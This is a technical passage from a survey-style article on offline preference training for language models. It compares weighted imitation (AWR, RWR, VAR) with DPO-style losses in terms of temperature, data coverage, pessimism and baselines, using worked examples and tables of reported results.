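Standardizing rewards across a batch sets one temperature for many prompts, while standardizing within each prompt removes real differences between prompts in how widely rewards are spread. For example, rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 then give the same weights as rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. De Vries and colleagues describe the same problem in GRPO, which gives too much credit for nearly meaningless differences and too little for large ones.

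The two adjustments can interact. In one set of experiments, He and colleagues used β = 0.05 with standardized advantages and a cap of 20. Without their method's other weight, described below, any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above average would reach the cap, so the weights would mostly separate above-average responses from below-average ones. This may partly explain why their results varied little with β.

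### Training time and learning rate

β sets the target of weighted imitation, but training starts at π_ref and may stop before it reaches the target. The number of steps and the learning rate then determine how far the policy moves.

Stopping early can closely resemble using a higher temperature. Suppose π_ref equals μ in the example and each response has its own logit. Training toward the β = 0.5 target with small gradient descent steps, and stopping when the KL divergence from μ reaches 0.45, gives a policy with an average reward of 1.81. Training fully to the β = 1 target gives the same divergence and an average reward of 1.85.

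When π_ref differs from μ, a short training run keeps some of the starting model's behaviour, while a long one replaces it with a reweighted version of the data. Unless developers add a penalty for moving away from π_ref, how much of that behaviour remains depends only on the length of training, the learning rate and the limits of the model.

Changing β also changes the size of the updates. In the example, halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the average weight by 3.5, which in plain gradient descent acts much like multiplying the learning rate by 3.5. Dividing by the average weight removes this effect. Without that step, runs that differ only in β also differ in how far they get towards their targets.

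### Anchoring to two policies

He and colleagues' method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), makes π_ref part of the target. In each round the current policy π_t generates new responses, and the objective penalizes distance from both the starting model and π_t:

E_π[A(y)] − β·[α·KL(π‖π_ref) + (1−α)·KL(π‖π_t)].

The parameter α, between 0 and 1, divides the penalty between the two policies. Adding the two KL terms gives, up to a constant, one KL divergence from π_ref(y)^α·π_t(y)^(1−α) after normalization. The target is this mixture multiplied by exp(A(y)/β). Since the responses come from π_t, the imitation weight is

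(π_ref(y)/π_t(y))^α · exp(A(y)/β).

*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version that gave each penalty its own coefficient. The sum of the two coefficients acted as the temperature.

The formula also shows that, over repeated rounds with exact fits and unchanged rewards, the policy stops changing when it is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/(αβ)), the RLHF optimum at temperature αβ. With α = 0.1, a value from the experiments, the policy can eventually move as far from the starting model as RLHF would at a tenth of the nominal temperature. With α = 0 there is no such stopping point, and selection sharpens every round. In the experiments, lowering α improved results and lengthened responses until, at α = 0, 8 percent of responses never ended properly.

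He and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on three tasks, with a larger Qwen2 model scoring the responses. The table shows how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred each trained model's responses to the starting model's:

| Method | Summarization | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on fixed data | 67.2% | 81.3% | 77.9% |
| DPO on new responses | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
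| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% |

Most of DAR's lead over GRPO comes from summarization. In the 2025 experiments, imitating only the best of several new responses scored 98.1 percent on summarization, almost the same as DAR. On helpfulness, it scored 88.3 percent, compared with 92.7 for DAR. DAR and best-response imitation also produced longer summaries than the other methods, which may have influenced the judge.

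The plots of reward against distance also show DAR ahead, but the distances are not comparable because DAR's is the α-weighted mixture of the two KL divergences. Since π_t is usually close to the new policy, this mixture can be much smaller than the distance from the starting model.

The repeated rounds can't be run on fixed data because they need new responses, which He and colleagues list as a limitation. If the starting model wrote the stored responses, π_ref(y)/μ(y) is 1 and the method reduces to AWR. If another model wrote them and its probabilities are available, the weight (π_ref(y)/μ(y))^α·exp(A(y)/β) moves the target's base only part of the way from μ to π_ref. In the earlier example with a better starting model, α = 0.5 and β = 1 give a target with an average reward of 2.31, between AWR's 1.85 and the RLHF optimum's 2.67. The effective sample size is 18 percent of the data, compared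 with 45 percent for AWR and 9 percent for the full correction. A small α also makes the ratios for long responses less extreme. At α = 0.1, a ratio of 17,000 becomes 2.7.

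## What happens when good responses are missing from the data

A real dataset contains only a few responses to each prompt, and the best possible one is often missing. Weighted imitation and DPO treat missing responses differently. Most of the theory on the subject concerns how well the data must cover a policy for training to reliably find it.

### Two kinds of coverage

The density ratio π(y)/μ(y) compares how often a policy gives a response with how often the response appears in the data. All-policy coverage, or global coverage, means that this ratio stays below some constant C for every response and every policy the model could represent. Single-policy coverage requires such a bound for only one policy, called the comparator. Under a guarantee based on single-policy coverage, the trained policy will do nearly as well as any comparator that the data cover.

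In the example with responses A to D, the worst-covered policy always gives D, so C is 1/0.05 = 20. For the tilted target at β = 1, the largest ratio is only 0.247/0.05 = 4.9.

Some theorems replace the largest ratio with an average, the χ² divergence:

χ²(π‖μ) = Σ_y π(y)²/μ(y) − 1.

The divergence χ²(q‖μ) is 19 when q is the policy that always gives D and 1.2 when q is the tilted target. Weighting the data toward a target q gives an effective sample size of exactly 1/(1 + χ²(q‖μ)) of the data. For the tilted target, this is the 45 percent found earlier.

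All-policy coverage is infeasible for text unless the policies are restricted. If there are N possible responses, at least one makes up at most 1/N of the data distribution, and a policy that always gives that response has a density ratio of at least N relative to the data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, N is about 10⁴⁷ even for ten-token responses.

### A fifth response

We now add a response E with a reward of 4 that never appears in the data. We assume that the starting model gives E a probability of 1 percent and divides the rest among A to D in the same proportions as μ. At β = 1, the RLHF optimum gives E a probability of 12 percent, and the average reward is 2.11.

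The target of weighted imitation assigns E zero probability at any temperature, because it multiplies each response's weight by its share of the data, and E's share is zero. If each response has its own logit, E's probability rises slightly at first, while the common response A is losing probability, but full training drives E's probability to zero. The average reward approaches 1.85.

The DPO loss contains no term for E, since no pair includes it. With separate logits, gradient descent never changes E's logit, so E's probability changes only when the sum of the other responses' exponentiated logits does. The first step raises it slightly, because DPO takes more probability from the common response A than it gives to the other compared responses. If judges follow Bradley–Terry, full training leaves E at 1.1 percent, whether its reward is 4 or −4. As in the earlier case of missing comparisons,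 other policies with the same loss give E a probability of 90 percent.

### Shared parameters

A language model computes the probabilities of all responses from the same parameters, so training on A to D also changes E. An extreme case is a model with a single adjustable number θ:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(θ·k(y)),

where the feature k is 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for A to E. DPO on A to D then finds θ = 1, which gives E 12 percent, exactly as in the RLHF optimum. Weighted imitation also raises E, from 1 percent to 7.8 percent, although its target contains no E at all. This model can't make D more likely relative to A without also making E more likely.

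The extrapolation works here because reward keeps rising with k. If k measured length and E were a rambling answer with no merit, both methods would raise E's probability just as much.

Song, Swamy and colleagues simulated both situations in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024). In the first, 100 responses shared 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons covered only half of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was in the other half, and lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the data. Online reinforcement learning did the same. In the second, 500 responses had no features in common, and DPO raised the average probability of the unseen half, although the data contained no information about whether those responses were good.

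Falling probabilities for preferred responses are not always a sign of failure. When responses share features, the data need to cover the relevant directions in feature space, and they can do so even if particular responses are missing.

Evidence from control tasks suggests that staying near stored behaviour can hurt performance. In Park and colleagues' comparisons, AWR usually did worse than a method that can move slightly beyond the stored actions when the estimated value rises in that direction. That method depends on a value estimate that stays accurate beyond the stored actions, just as DPO depends on features that extrapolate correctly.

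### Why DPO needs all-policy coverage

Song and colleagues also proved a difference between DPO and online RLHF. They assume that the starting model wrote the responses, that judges follow Bradley–Terry, and that true rewards are bounded. They also assume that DPO has learned an implicit reward with a mean squared error of at most ε on the data. Without all-policy coverage, a policy that meets this error bound can still have a regularized objective of minus infinity.

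The proof uses two responses that the starting model can produce and a third that it can't. If the implicit rewards of the first two are too low by √ε, their probabilities are too low by a factor of exp(−√ε/β), and the missing probability goes to the third response. With √ε = 0.1, about 10 percent of the probability moves there at β = 1 and 63 percent at β = 0.1. The KL penalty is then infinite because the starting model gives the third response zero probability. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its penalty would be finite, but the same amount of probability could move.

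All-policy coverage is also sufficient, because DPO then falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times C·√ε. The same kind of counterexample applies to IPO.

Online RLHF needs less. If the reward model's outputs never exceed R′ in size, the trained policy satisfies

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β,

so the data have to cover only policies within this distance. The shortfall is then proportional to the largest density ratio among those policies. That can still be an enormous number. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on KL is 20, which allows a density ratio of e²⁰, or about 485 million. Song and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth and therefore assume that the ratio is reasonably small.

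Their remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds a reverse KL penalty to DPO. Estimating the penalty requires fresh responses from the model but no new rankings. They compared the two methods on summarization, with GPT-4 as the judge:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
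| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rates were still below published results for PPO, so drift from the reference policy doesn't explain all of the difference between DPO and online training.

### Penalizing large density ratios

KL allows such large ratios because it grows only with their logarithm. A penalty based on χ² grows with the ratio itself. Suppose the objective is E_π[r(y)] − (β/2)·χ²(π‖μ). Its optimum is

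π(y) = μ(y)·max(r(y) − λ, 0)/β,

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one. The density ratio now rises linearly with reward instead of exponentially. In the example, λ is zero at β = 0.95, and the optimum is exactly the target of reward-weighted regression. The oldest form of weighted imitation therefore already contains a χ² penalty.

The penalty limits the damage from a mistaken reward. If the reward model scored D at 6 instead of 3, D's share would rise only from 0.16 to 0.30, whereas under exponential weights it would rise to 0.87.

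*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds such a penalty to DPO. Its method, χPO, replaces log z in the implicit reward with z + log z, where z = π(y)/π_ref(y). This also makes the loss sensitive to probability leaking away from both responses. Suppose z is 2 for the preferred response and 0.5 for the rejected one. If both fall to a tenth of those values, the gap in log z stays at 1.39, but the gap in z + log z falls from 2.89 to 1.54.

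With a suitable β, the shortfall of a policy trained on the new objective from a comparator provably scales with the square root of the comparator's coverage coefficient divided by the number of comparisons. The theorem assumes that π_ref wrote the responses, that judges follow Bradley–Terry with bounded rewards, and that the model can represent the objective's optimum. Offline preference training therefore doesn't inherently require all-policy coverage; DPO requires it because of the particular penalty it uses. But the guarantee doesn't help when the comparator depends on responses π_ref never gives.

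### Imitation as pessimism

Adding ordinary imitation to a contrastive loss can also protect against missing coverage. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues this for a DPO-style loss combined with supervised fine-tuning, and interprets the imitation term as an adversary that chooses the reward function.

For any reward function R, let π_R be the policy proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(R(y)/β), with normalizing sum Z_R. Its regularized objective under R is β log Z_R. Subtracting the data's average reward under R gives

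β log Z_R − E_μ[R(y)] = −β·E_μ[log(π_R(y)/π_ref(y))].

Up to constants, the left side is the improvement R predicts over the data, and the right side is the imitation loss of π_R. So when several reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, adding an imitation term selects the one that predicts the least improvement, an approach reinforcement learning researchers call pessimism.

In the example, the comparisons don't constrain R(E). Raising it increases Z_R and changes nothing else, so the pessimistic choice is to make R(E) as low as possible, and E's probability goes to zero. If E is actually good, this lowers the regularized objective only a little, from 1.52 to 1.39 at β = 1. But if E's reward were 0 and the policy gave it 90 percent probability, the objective would be 5.1 below the optimum.

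### Updates that leave the optimum in place

Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study which updates on fixed data can find the optimal policy. They consider updates of the form

E_μ[ω(y)·A(y)·∇log π(y)],

where ω is a weight and A is an advantage. The advantage is either r(y) − b, with a baseline b, or the KL-regularized version r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − b. An update is consistent if it leaves the optimal policy where it is.

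Without the KL term, consistency requires ω to be proportional to the importance weight π*(y)/μ(y) at the optimum, except for responses whose reward equals the baseline. For long responses, this weight varies greatly because it is a product of many token ratios. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest earlier ratio instead of by all the earlier ratios. This made training more stable, but it introduces bias, so the correction is no longer exact.

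The KL term allows another choice of baseline. At the RLHF optimum, r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) equals β log Z for every response, which is 1.40 in the example. If the baseline is the average of this quantity over the data, every advantage is zero at the optimum, so the policy does not change, wherever the responses came from.

The resulting update is gradient descent, up to a constant factor, on the variance of

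h(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

over the data. The APA loss described earlier fits nearly the same quantity but assumes that Z is 1. Using the variance removes that assumption, so a perfect fit in the example would reach an average reward of 1.85 instead of 1.63.

A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws, so this loss, like DPO's, depends only on gaps between responses. It also says nothing about E. Accordingly, Cao and colleagues' first regret bound needs all-policy coverage. Regret here is the shortfall in the regularized objective, and the bound is, up to constants,

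(H + B)·√((1 + C)·log(|Π|/ζ)/n).

H is the maximum response length, and each token has a reward between 0 and 1. B limits the size of β log(π/π_ref), and C is the largest χ² coverage coefficient of any policy, summed over token positions. |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent, n is the number of prompts, and ζ is the probability that the bound fails. The theorem assumes that one of these |Π| policies is optimal.

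### A lower baseline adds imitation

Subtracting a constant δ from the baseline adds δ to every advantage. This adds an ordinary imitation term to the update, just as adding a constant to linear weights does. It also makes the method pessimistic, by the argument above.

Cao and colleagues prove that the second bound then depends on only one comparator:

(χ²(comparator‖μ) + (H + B)²·log(N/ζ))/√n.

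The χ² term is again a sum over token positions, and N measures the size of the policy class. The required shift shrinks as 1/√n, so the optimum stays nearly stationary when there are many prompts.

The proof assumes the model can represent the normalized geometric mixture of any two of its policies. Models that choose one token at a time may not satisfy this, and Cao and colleagues leave the problem open. The theorem therefore supports adding imitation, but it doesn't strictly apply to the language models that motivate it.

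The regret bounds also do not cover weighted imitation with exponential weights, or rewards fitted to rankings. They assume that each stored response comes with its true reward, so errors in a fitted reward would need a separate analysis.

If μ equals π_ref, the exponential weight exp(r(y)/β) equals Z·π*(y)/μ(y). This is an importance weight, so by the consistency result the RLHF optimum is stationary. If another model wrote the responses, the exponential weight is not proportional to π*/μ, which fits the earlier result that AWR then has a different target.

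At high temperatures, exp(A/β) is approximately (A + β)/β, so the weights are nearly proportional to advantages with the baseline lowered by β. The resulting update resembles the pessimistic update but lacks its KL term, so the single-policy guarantee doesn't carry over.

### Signed weights and collapse

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study lowered baselines without the KL term. They weight each log-probability by r(y) − V and ask where training ends for different baselines V. If every response has its own logit and V is below the average reward of the data, the policy converges to

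π(y) = max(μ(y)(r(y) − V) − τ, 0)/(E_μ[r] − V),

where τ makes the probabilities sum to one. Some weights may be negative. The loss can then fall without limit, but the policy still settles down. These are the results for the original example, where the average reward is 0.95:

| Baseline V | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 1.84 |
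| 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 1.94 |
| 0.75 to 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |

Raising the baseline V improves the average reward but eventually eliminates D, the best response, because D is rare. Collecting new responses from the trained policy would not bring D back. In general, Arnal and colleagues prove that the policy usually collapses to a single response once V reaches the data's average reward. Above that point, the final policy depends on where training started.

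The same pattern appeared in a simulation with 100 options and in language models trained on mathematics problems. The language models generated eight responses per problem, each rewarded 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The baseline was the average reward of the eight responses plus an adjustable shift. Each version of the model supplied the training responses for 250 steps, so the data were stale but not permanently fixed.

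With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all seven runs with no shift collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 made training more stable. Accuracy on the training problems improved as the shift approached zero from below, and accuracy on test problems followed the same pattern less strongly. Positive shifts made training collapse sooner.

As a side effect, the shift makes the model imitate its own mistakes on problems it never solves. When all eight answers are wrong, the average reward is −1, so each answer gets a weight of +0.1. The weight is small, but hard problems produce many groups with no correct answer.

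*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also interprets the shift as added imitation of an older policy's responses. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* instead keeps the full weight on good responses and multiplies the weight on bad ones by π(y)/μ(y), capped at 1. The downward push on a bad response then fades as the model stops producing it, and training stays stable without a lowered baseline. In tests on grade-school mathematics with Llama 3 8B, this method outperformed DPO, while unmodified negative weights damaged the model.

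A lowered baseline seems less useful when responses are fresh, meaning the current policy wrote them. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, varied the balance between successes and failures in online training on programming problems. Giving successes more weight made the model's token choices less varied. They recommend starting with equal total weight on successes and failures, and emphasizing failures only if variety collapses. This is nearly the opposite of what Arnal and colleagues recommend for stale data. Both results are consistent with the theory, since a constant baseline doesn't bias the gradient when responses are fresh.

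### Varying coverage while holding rewards fixed

Cao and colleagues tested their bounds on an artificial problem with 64 possible responses, each a sequence of six choices between two actions. At every step, one action earned a reward of 1 and the other −1, and π_ref gave each action equal probability. The behaviour policy took the worse action with probability ε, so lowering ε reduced all-policy coverage without changing any reward.

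The table gives the median regret with 128 groups of eight responses at β = 0.8. The last column is not from their experiment; it is the regret that exponential weights would have with unlimited data, calculated from the target μ(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z:

| ε | All-policy coefficient | Variance loss | With lowered baseline | Exponential weights (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10¹² | 1.329 | 0.059 | 0.356 |
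| 0.1 | 10⁶ | 0.905 | 0.003 | 0.240 |
| 0.2 | 16,000 | 0.253 | 0.001 | 0.147 |
| 0.3 | 1,400 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.075 |

The variance loss fails when coverage is poor because it doesn't constrain responses missing from the data. In a harder version with ε = 0.001 and β = 0.4, its regret stayed near 1.5 even with a million groups. Exponential weights avoid that failure but have a different error because they tilt μ instead of π_ref. They do better than the variance loss at the three lower values of ε and worse at ε = 0.3. Adding a little imitation to the variance loss does better than both in every row.

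Pessimism still works only if the data cover the comparator policy. At ε = 0.01 and β = 1.6, the optimal policy takes the worse action 22 percent of the time, far more often than that action appears in the data. Lowering the baseline reduced regret only from 0.782 to 0.769 in this case.

The experiment doesn't show whether weighted imitation or DPO is the better choice. It included neither method, and its policies had a separate parameter for each action in each situation, so they couldn't extrapolate. Lowering ε also raised the data's average reward, so the results mix the effect of coverage with the effect of better data.

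A cleaner test would change only which responses the data contain, keeping the reward function, starting model, temperature and average reward of the data fixed. In the original example, giving A, B, C and D shares of 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 and 0 removes D but leaves the average reward at 0.95. At β = 1, the weighted-imitation target's average reward then falls from 1.85 to 1.46. If the starting model still gives D a 5 percent probability, DPO with separate logits reaches an average reward of 1.54, and DPO with the single shared parameter still reaches 1.85.

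The equivalent test on a language model would remove the best responses from a large dataset and replace others to restore the average. The missing responses would resemble those still in the dataset in one condition but not in the other, and each condition would be used to train models with DPO, exponential weights, and DPO plus imitation. If DPO kept its advantage only in the first condition, this would suggest that it extrapolates through shared parameters. If it did worse than imitation in the second, the likely cause would be leaking probability.

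## Direct comparisons of weighted imitation and DPO on the same data

The two main sets of experiments that compare weighted imitation with DPO-style methods on the same fixed data reach opposite conclusions. Tajwar and colleagues found that DPO and IPO do better than weighted imitation when good responses are unlikely under the starting model. Du and colleagues found that a form of weighted imitation scored higher than DPO on nearly every model they trained. Much of the disagreement seems to come from who wrote the responses and how well each study tuned the losing method.

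### Experiments where contrastive losses won

Tajwar and colleagues began with an artificial problem whose reward they knew exactly. Each response is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and its reward is the average of its tokens' rewards. The reference policy's distribution is centred near token 15. One reward function peaks at token 20, close to that centre, and another peaks at token 70. Under the reference policy, token 70 is about nine times less likely than token 15, so a response of ten token 70s is over two billion times less likely than a response of ten token 15s.

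They sampled ten responses per prompt from the reference policy and trained a transformer with only 0.9 million parameters on them. They compared RWR with exponential weights, imitation of the best of the ten, IPO, and best-of-ten imitation with an added term that lowers the probability of the other nine. IPO and best-of-ten imitation with the added term learned better policies than RWR and plain best-of-ten imitation. The gap between RWR and IPO was smaller when the reward peaked at token 20. In a simpler problem with one-token responses and a similarly placed peak, plain best-of-ten imitation beat IPO.

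RWR did not outperform IPO, even though it had more information. RWR was trained on the exact rewards, while IPO was trained only on which response in each pair was better.

The push-down term may not explain all of the difference. The usual temperature in these experiments was 0.1 on standardized rewards, so a response whose reward was one standard deviation higher than another's got 22,000 times the weight. RWR therefore learned from little more than the best response in each group, whereas IPO learned from all 45 pairs. Adding the push-down term to best-of-ten imitation also brought the nine unused responses into training. RWR at a higher temperature would have used more of the data without pushing anything down, which would help separate the effect of the push-down term from the effect of using more data.

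The next experiments trained language models to write responses of a particular length. In one task, shorter was always better, and in another, the ideal length was 203 tokens, the average in the dataset. A third task again favoured short responses, but the researchers first truncated 95 percent of the responses in the dataset to random, mostly short lengths. DPO did better than RWR on both tasks that favoured short responses. The two methods did about equally well on the 203-token task, where the ideal length was common in the dataset.

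The table gives some final results. The RWR runs in the table sampled new responses during training, which should help RWR compared with training on fixed data:

| Method | Artificial problem, peak at token 70 (reward) | Shorter is better (tokens) | Shorter is better, truncated data (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO or DPO, fixed data | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR, new responses | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
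| IPO or DPO, new responses | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

With new responses, RWR overtook fixed-data IPO on the artificial problem. On the first length task, RWR with new responses still averaged 65.5 tokens, while DPO reached a single token using only fixed data. On the truncated data, the results for fixed-data DPO and RWR varied too much to show which method was better.

The length tasks suit DPO because the reward keeps rising as responses get shorter. A model that learns this trend from pairs of ordinary responses can continue it beyond the data, as the one-parameter model did with response E. The target in weighted imitation contains only stored responses.

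For ordinary instructions, the researchers compared DPO with Pref-FT, which imitates the preferred response in each pair and ignores the other. In the AlpacaFarm experiment, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote two responses per prompt, and a separate reward model labelled them. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the responses came from several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers trained Mistral-7B. DPO raised the reward more than Pref-FT on both datasets.

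Pref-FT is a mild form of weighted imitation. On AlpacaFarm, where the starting model wrote both responses, the KL divergence of Pref-FT's target from the starting model is at most log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19, by the best-of-k formula. In the running example, imitating the better of two responses gives an average reward of 1.45, compared with 1.85 for exponential weights at β = 1. DPO has no such limit, and Tajwar and colleagues tried four values of its β, from 0.01 to 0.5. Comparing DPO with exponential weights, or with imitation of the best of many responses, would have been a harder test for DPO.

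On AlpacaFarm, DPO lowered the probability of both preferred and rejected responses, while on UltraFeedback it raised the probability of preferred responses and lowered that of rejected ones. Pref-FT raised both on both datasets, even though it trained only on preferred responses. Tajwar and colleagues think DPO could separate the UltraFeedback responses because those responses came from models of different ability and so differed more in content, and because Mistral-7B is a larger model. In the artificial problem, IPO raised the probability of preferred responses when there were few prompts, but could lower the probability of both kinds when there were many.

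### RWR with nearly equal weights

An earlier study found that RWR was worse than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 responses scored by a reward model. They compared five methods on 160 prompts, with GPT-4 as one of the judges:

| Method | Average GPT-4 score |
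|---|---|
| RWR, exponential weights | 5.62 |
| Imitation of responses with above-average rewards | 6.05 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.45 |
| PPO | 7.02 |
| Conditional alignment | 7.06 |

Human raters put RWR last too. The study did not include DPO, but it did test exponential weights on ordinary assistant data.

The temperature probably explains much of RWR's poor result. Hu and colleagues standardized the rewards and set β = 5. Most rewards were between −2.5 and 2.5, so most weights were between 0.61 and 1.65. If the rewards were roughly normal, the effective sample size was 96 percent of the data, and the weights raised the target's average reward by only 0.2 standard deviations, whereas keeping only above-average responses would have raised it by 0.8.

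RWR was therefore close to plain imitation of a mixed dataset. Part of that dataset came from the reward model's training pairs, which include rejected responses, while the supervised baseline trained on instruction data alone. Stronger selection might have helped, since the filtered version did better than RWR in both evaluations. But human raters ranked the filtered version above the supervised baseline and GPT-4 scored it below, so it is unclear whether temperature was the only cause.

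Conditional alignment trained on the same responses and scores, but with each response's score in the prompt. During generation, the prompt specified a score of 5.0. The result shows that the dataset contained useful information that training with nearly flat weights did not capture.

### Variational alignment with re-weighting

Du and colleagues call their method variational alignment with re-weighting (VAR). It minimizes forward KL from the RLHF optimum to the policy. If π_ref wrote the responses, this gives the loss

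−E[(exp(r(y)/β)/Z)·log π(y)].

These are the exponential weights of AWR divided by each prompt's Z, so that every prompt counts equally.

In the main experiments, they trained ten models on OffsetBias, a preference dataset with 8,500 examples. They ran each method both from the base model, which had only had pretraining, and after supervised fine-tuning. A reward model called OffsetBiasRM supplied the rewards for VAR's weights and also scored the trained models' answers to test prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. These are the average scores:

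| Model | DPO from base | VAR from base | DPO after fine-tuning | VAR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.6 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 55.9 | 59.0 | 58.7 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56.4 | 65.7 | 59.9 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.2 | 67.2 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
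| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.4 | 68.0 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, 4-bit | 34.0 | 48.7 | 30.6 | 52.5 |

VAR scored higher in 19 of the 20 comparisons. When GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the preferred answers in the test set, VAR did better than DPO on every model except Llama 2 13B, where the methods were about equal, and Qwen2.5 14B, where DPO was slightly better.

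Du and colleagues also trained Llama models that had already been through RLHF. The 8B model's answers won 71 percent of comparisons after VAR and 49 percent after DPO. On the 3B model, DPO did better on harmlessness, with 76 percent against VAR's 63 percent.

A second experiment used 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with four responses from different models. VAR trained on the highest-scored response, and DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored responses as a pair. The experiment also included advantage-leftover-lunch (A-LoL), a 2024 method by Baheti and colleagues. As Du and colleagues describe it, A-LoL weights each response by its advantage multiplied by π(y)/π_ref(y), and clips that ratio to keep training stable. The table shows average accuracy on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning:

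| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.8 | 61.8 |
| DPO | 20.9 | 57.4 |
| A-LoL | 22.7 | 62.4 |
| VAR | 24.2 | 68.4 |

DPO's poor average on Qwen comes largely from programming, where accuracy was 64.6 percent before training, 33.5 percent after DPO, and 68.9 percent after VAR. This difference is better evidence of how well each method preserves existing abilities than of how well it teaches the model to follow preferences.

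The results on conversation were mixed. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 8.7 percent and VAR had 8.3 percent. On Arena-Hard, which uses more difficult prompts, VAR scored 10.8, DPO 8.6, and the base model 8.4.

Du and colleagues criticize A-LoL for barely separating responses with similar rewards, but their example uses raw rewards, whereas A-LoL uses advantages. In the example, rewards of 100 and 99 give the two responses almost equal weight, while exponential weighting at β = 1 gives the better one 73 percent. If the baseline is 99.5, however, the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, which separate the responses sharply. Like all linear weights, A-LoL's depend on where zero falls.

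Du and colleagues describe VAR as over five times faster than GRPO. That holds on Llama 3.2 3B, where an epoch took 37 minutes with VAR and 188 with GRPO (a ratio of 5.1), but not on Qwen2.5 3B, where the times were 42 and 174 minutes (a ratio of 4.1). VAR's reward scoring was done before training began. GRPO scored slightly higher than VAR on Qwen, 68.2 to 67.3. On Llama, VAR scored 61.5 and GRPO 60.3, but DPO after fine-tuning reached 69.0 on the same test, so that GRPO run was a weak baseline.

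### Does the reward cancel from VAR's weights?

VAR needs an estimate of Z for each prompt. The published algorithm computes it from the B responses in a training batch, where y_i is the prompt's own response and the others usually belong to other prompts:

Ẑ = (1/B)·Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β)·π_ref(y_j).

Both r and π_ref here treat every y_j as an answer to prompt i. An answer to one question is almost impossible as an answer to an unrelated one, so π_ref(y_j) is negligible for all the other responses. Only the prompt's own response remains in the sum:

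Ẑ ≈ exp(r(y_i)/β)·π_ref(y_i)/B.

Dividing exp(r(y_i)/β) by this estimate gives a weight of B/π_ref(y_i), which does not depend on the reward. For example, with B = 8 and π_ref(y_i) = 0.05, the weight is 160 whether the reward is 3 or −3.

The remaining weight favours responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. If π_ref equals μ, the two cancel and the target gives every response in the data the same probability. In the running example, this uniform target would raise the average reward from 0.95 to 1.5, but only because the better responses happen to be rarer.

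The problem comes from the factor π_ref(y_j). If the responses had been sampled from π_ref given prompt i, a plain average of exp(r/β) would estimate Z, since sampling already accounts for their probabilities. Du and colleagues justify the factor by assuming that a large batch spreads evenly over all possible responses, but eight answers to eight different questions don't spread that way.

This cancellation follows from the published formula, but the released code may work differently. A 200-token response with a probability of 0.5 per token would have a weight of about 10⁶¹, so smooth training suggests that the code does some rescaling. It might use the average log-probability per token, which would keep the other responses from vanishing from the sum. But those responses would still be poor answers to prompt i and should get low rewards. Unless β is large compared with the difference in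 rewards, the prompt's own response would dominate the sum, and its weight would depend only weakly on its reward.

If a batch contained two responses to the same prompt, their weights would have the same Ẑ, so the ratio of the weights would be the correct exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), but random shuffling rarely produces such a batch.

In the UltraFeedback experiment, VAR trained on one response per prompt, which the researchers had already chosen as the best of four. Even with a perfect estimate of Z, the weights could only make some prompts count more than others. Batch sizes of 2, 4 and 8 gave Qwen average accuracies of 67.5, 68.3 and 68.4 percent. Estimating Z from responses sampled from π_ref for each prompt gave 68.3 percent.

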